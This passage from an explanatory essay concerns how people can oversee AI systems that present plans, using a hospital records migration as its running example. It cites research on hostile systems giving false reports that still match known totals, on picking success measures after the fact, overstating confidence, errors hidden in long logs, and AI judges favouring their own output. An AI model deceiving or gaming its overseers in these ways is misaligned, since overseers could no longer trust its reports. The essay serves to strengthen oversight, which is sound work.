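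The system also has no incentive to recommend good plans over bad ones. If telling them apart takes any effort, it does better by recommending 30 plans at random, of which only 9 would be good on average. If it slightly favored bad plans, perhaps because they are easier to write up, the result would be worse. Watching totals can stop inflated grades, but she still has to check some individual cases to know that the grades mean anything. She also needs many similar cases, which a hospital that moves its records once won't have.

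Totals give even less protection against a hostile system. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a treatment that 40% of patients need. The designer gives an AI system information that divides patients into the 40% who need the treatment and the 60% who don't. A hostile system could report that nobody in the smaller group needs it and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the known total, but a doctor who believed it would treat only patients who don't need the treatment.

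Their remedy is to limit the share of cases the system can influence. If a quarter of patients need the treatment and the system can single out only 1% of patients, it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1%. An honest system could then help only 1% too. This result is also theoretical, and it concerns a more hostile system than one that merely seeks approval.

### Complete records and tests named beforehand

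With a log of every run, the overseer can count the attempts behind each result, which she can't do from totals. The server should write the log so that she doesn't have to rely on the system's own count.

Even with a complete list of runs, the system can still choose afterwards what counts as success. Suppose the hospital could measure a rehearsal in 20 ways, and that a good plan meets each target 60% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, independently. If the head of IT names one measure beforehand, a good plan is six times as likely as a bad one to meet its target. If the system picks the measure afterwards, almost all good plans will have met at least one target, but so will 88% of bad ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.1.

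A rule that tests must be named is of little use if nobody enforces it, as the missing drug trial results show. A hospital is better protected if the system can run tests only on the hospital's own server, because the log will miss any tests the developer can run elsewhere without the hospital's knowledge.

Rappoport finds that requiring reports while the work is under way never helps the overseer if the final evidence shows which investigations the presenter carried out and in what order. For example, if the system can run the speed test only after the conversion test, a speed test result shows that it ran the conversion test first. If it can run the tests in any order, early reports help some overseers, depending on what they want and what they already believe.

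The record should also state how sure the system is. The system can exaggerate its confidence without penalty unless someone compares its stated probability with the outcome, but a suitable scoring rule can reward honesty. Suppose the system loses the square of the gap between its stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If a plan has a 70% chance of working, the system loses 0.21 on average by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%. It therefore does better by truthfully saying 70%, as long as the extra approval it would get for saying 90% is worth less than 0.04.

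### Can people find the errors in an AI's record?

A complete record helps only if someone can find the important parts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses websites and runs code for a user. Its ordinary display lists its plan and actions, with summaries and screenshots.

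In one task from the initial study, participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the system couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none found the right answer. The record contained the information the others needed, but they had to read a long list of steps to find it.

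The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the system's steps, a written explanation with links to the evidence, and a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right, together with the assumptions the system had made. Someone can write the checklist's requirements before the system starts, so this is the closest test of naming checks in advance with an AI presenter.

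| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist did best, but the evidence is limited. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 15 of 23 judgements for the checklist and 9 of 23 for the flowchart, and the summaries covered different tasks. The researchers also ticked a requirement whenever the system reported meeting it, even if the report was false, so an overseer using such a list would have to check the ticks independently.

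Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the steps looked reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this, since it showed a sensible sequence but hid how well the system had carried out each step. A migration plan can have the same problem. "Convert the records, count them, test the results" is a good procedure, but the description doesn't show whether the test covers only ten records.

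For the last study, the researchers built a new display around requirements and assumptions. People using it found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the system was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. A clearer display can therefore save an overseer time while making her more confident in her mistakes. She could use that time to run her own test.

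### AI systems as checkers

An AI helper can read a log of any length, rerun the tests and look up every quotation. These are mechanical jobs, and their results are easy to confirm. Helpers are less reliable at judging the work as a whole. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that the models it tested preferred their own output to better human work.

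If the head of IT asked such a model to choose between its own plan and a contractor's, it might choose its own even if the contractor's was better. Hiding who wrote each plan may not be enough, since the model could still favour its own style. A model from another developer may be a safer judge, but models trained on similar ratings may share preferences.

A copy of the presenting model may miss the same faults. Suppose a plan starts with 20 faults, and the model recognises 16 of them and corrects those before submitting the plan. A second copy that recognises the same kinds of fault will find none of the remaining four, so its approval will add no evidence of the plan's quality. A different model that catches 80% of faults, independently of the first, would find about three of the four.

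Helpers can waste an overseer's time with false alarms too. If the head of IT had a helper no better than the AI judges of medical notes, she would investigate about 16 reported omissions for each real one. GPT-4's suggestions didn't help the people checking its answers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, but the model-written criticisms Leike mentions did help people find flaws.

The kind of answer she asks for may explain part of the difference. She can't easily check a claim like "The plan is sound", but she can confirm "Patient record 48,112 has lost its allergy warning" in a minute, whichever model wrote it and whatever goal it was trained toward. She can also measure how much a helper misses by planting a few known faults in a copy of the plan and counting how many it finds. That count is a fair guide only if the planted faults resemble the real ones.

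### Who has a reason to check?

Even an easy check may take more effort than it is worth to the person doing it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* models users who keep delegating as long as enough of the output seems right, and who change strategy when they notice too many errors. Users don't respond to errors they don't notice, so a system that makes its errors hard to see can keep their trust without deserving it.

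The paper argues that delegation can make sense for each user and still lower the standards that all of them rely on. It calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not contributing, although all would be better off if everyone did. Suppose two hospitals use the same AI system, and a thorough check takes resources worth 3 units to a hospital. The developer corrects any faults the check reveals, which is worth 2 to each hospital. A hospital that checks alone loses 1, while the other gains 2 without checking. If both check and find different faults, each gains 1, but either could gain 2 by leaving the work to the other, so neither checks and both get 0.

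The proposed remedy is to make checking a shared obligation through professional standards or institutional rules. In the example, each hospital would be better off by 1 if a health authority required both to check. The paper's argument is theoretical, and how much real users check will also depend on how often the errors they miss harm them.
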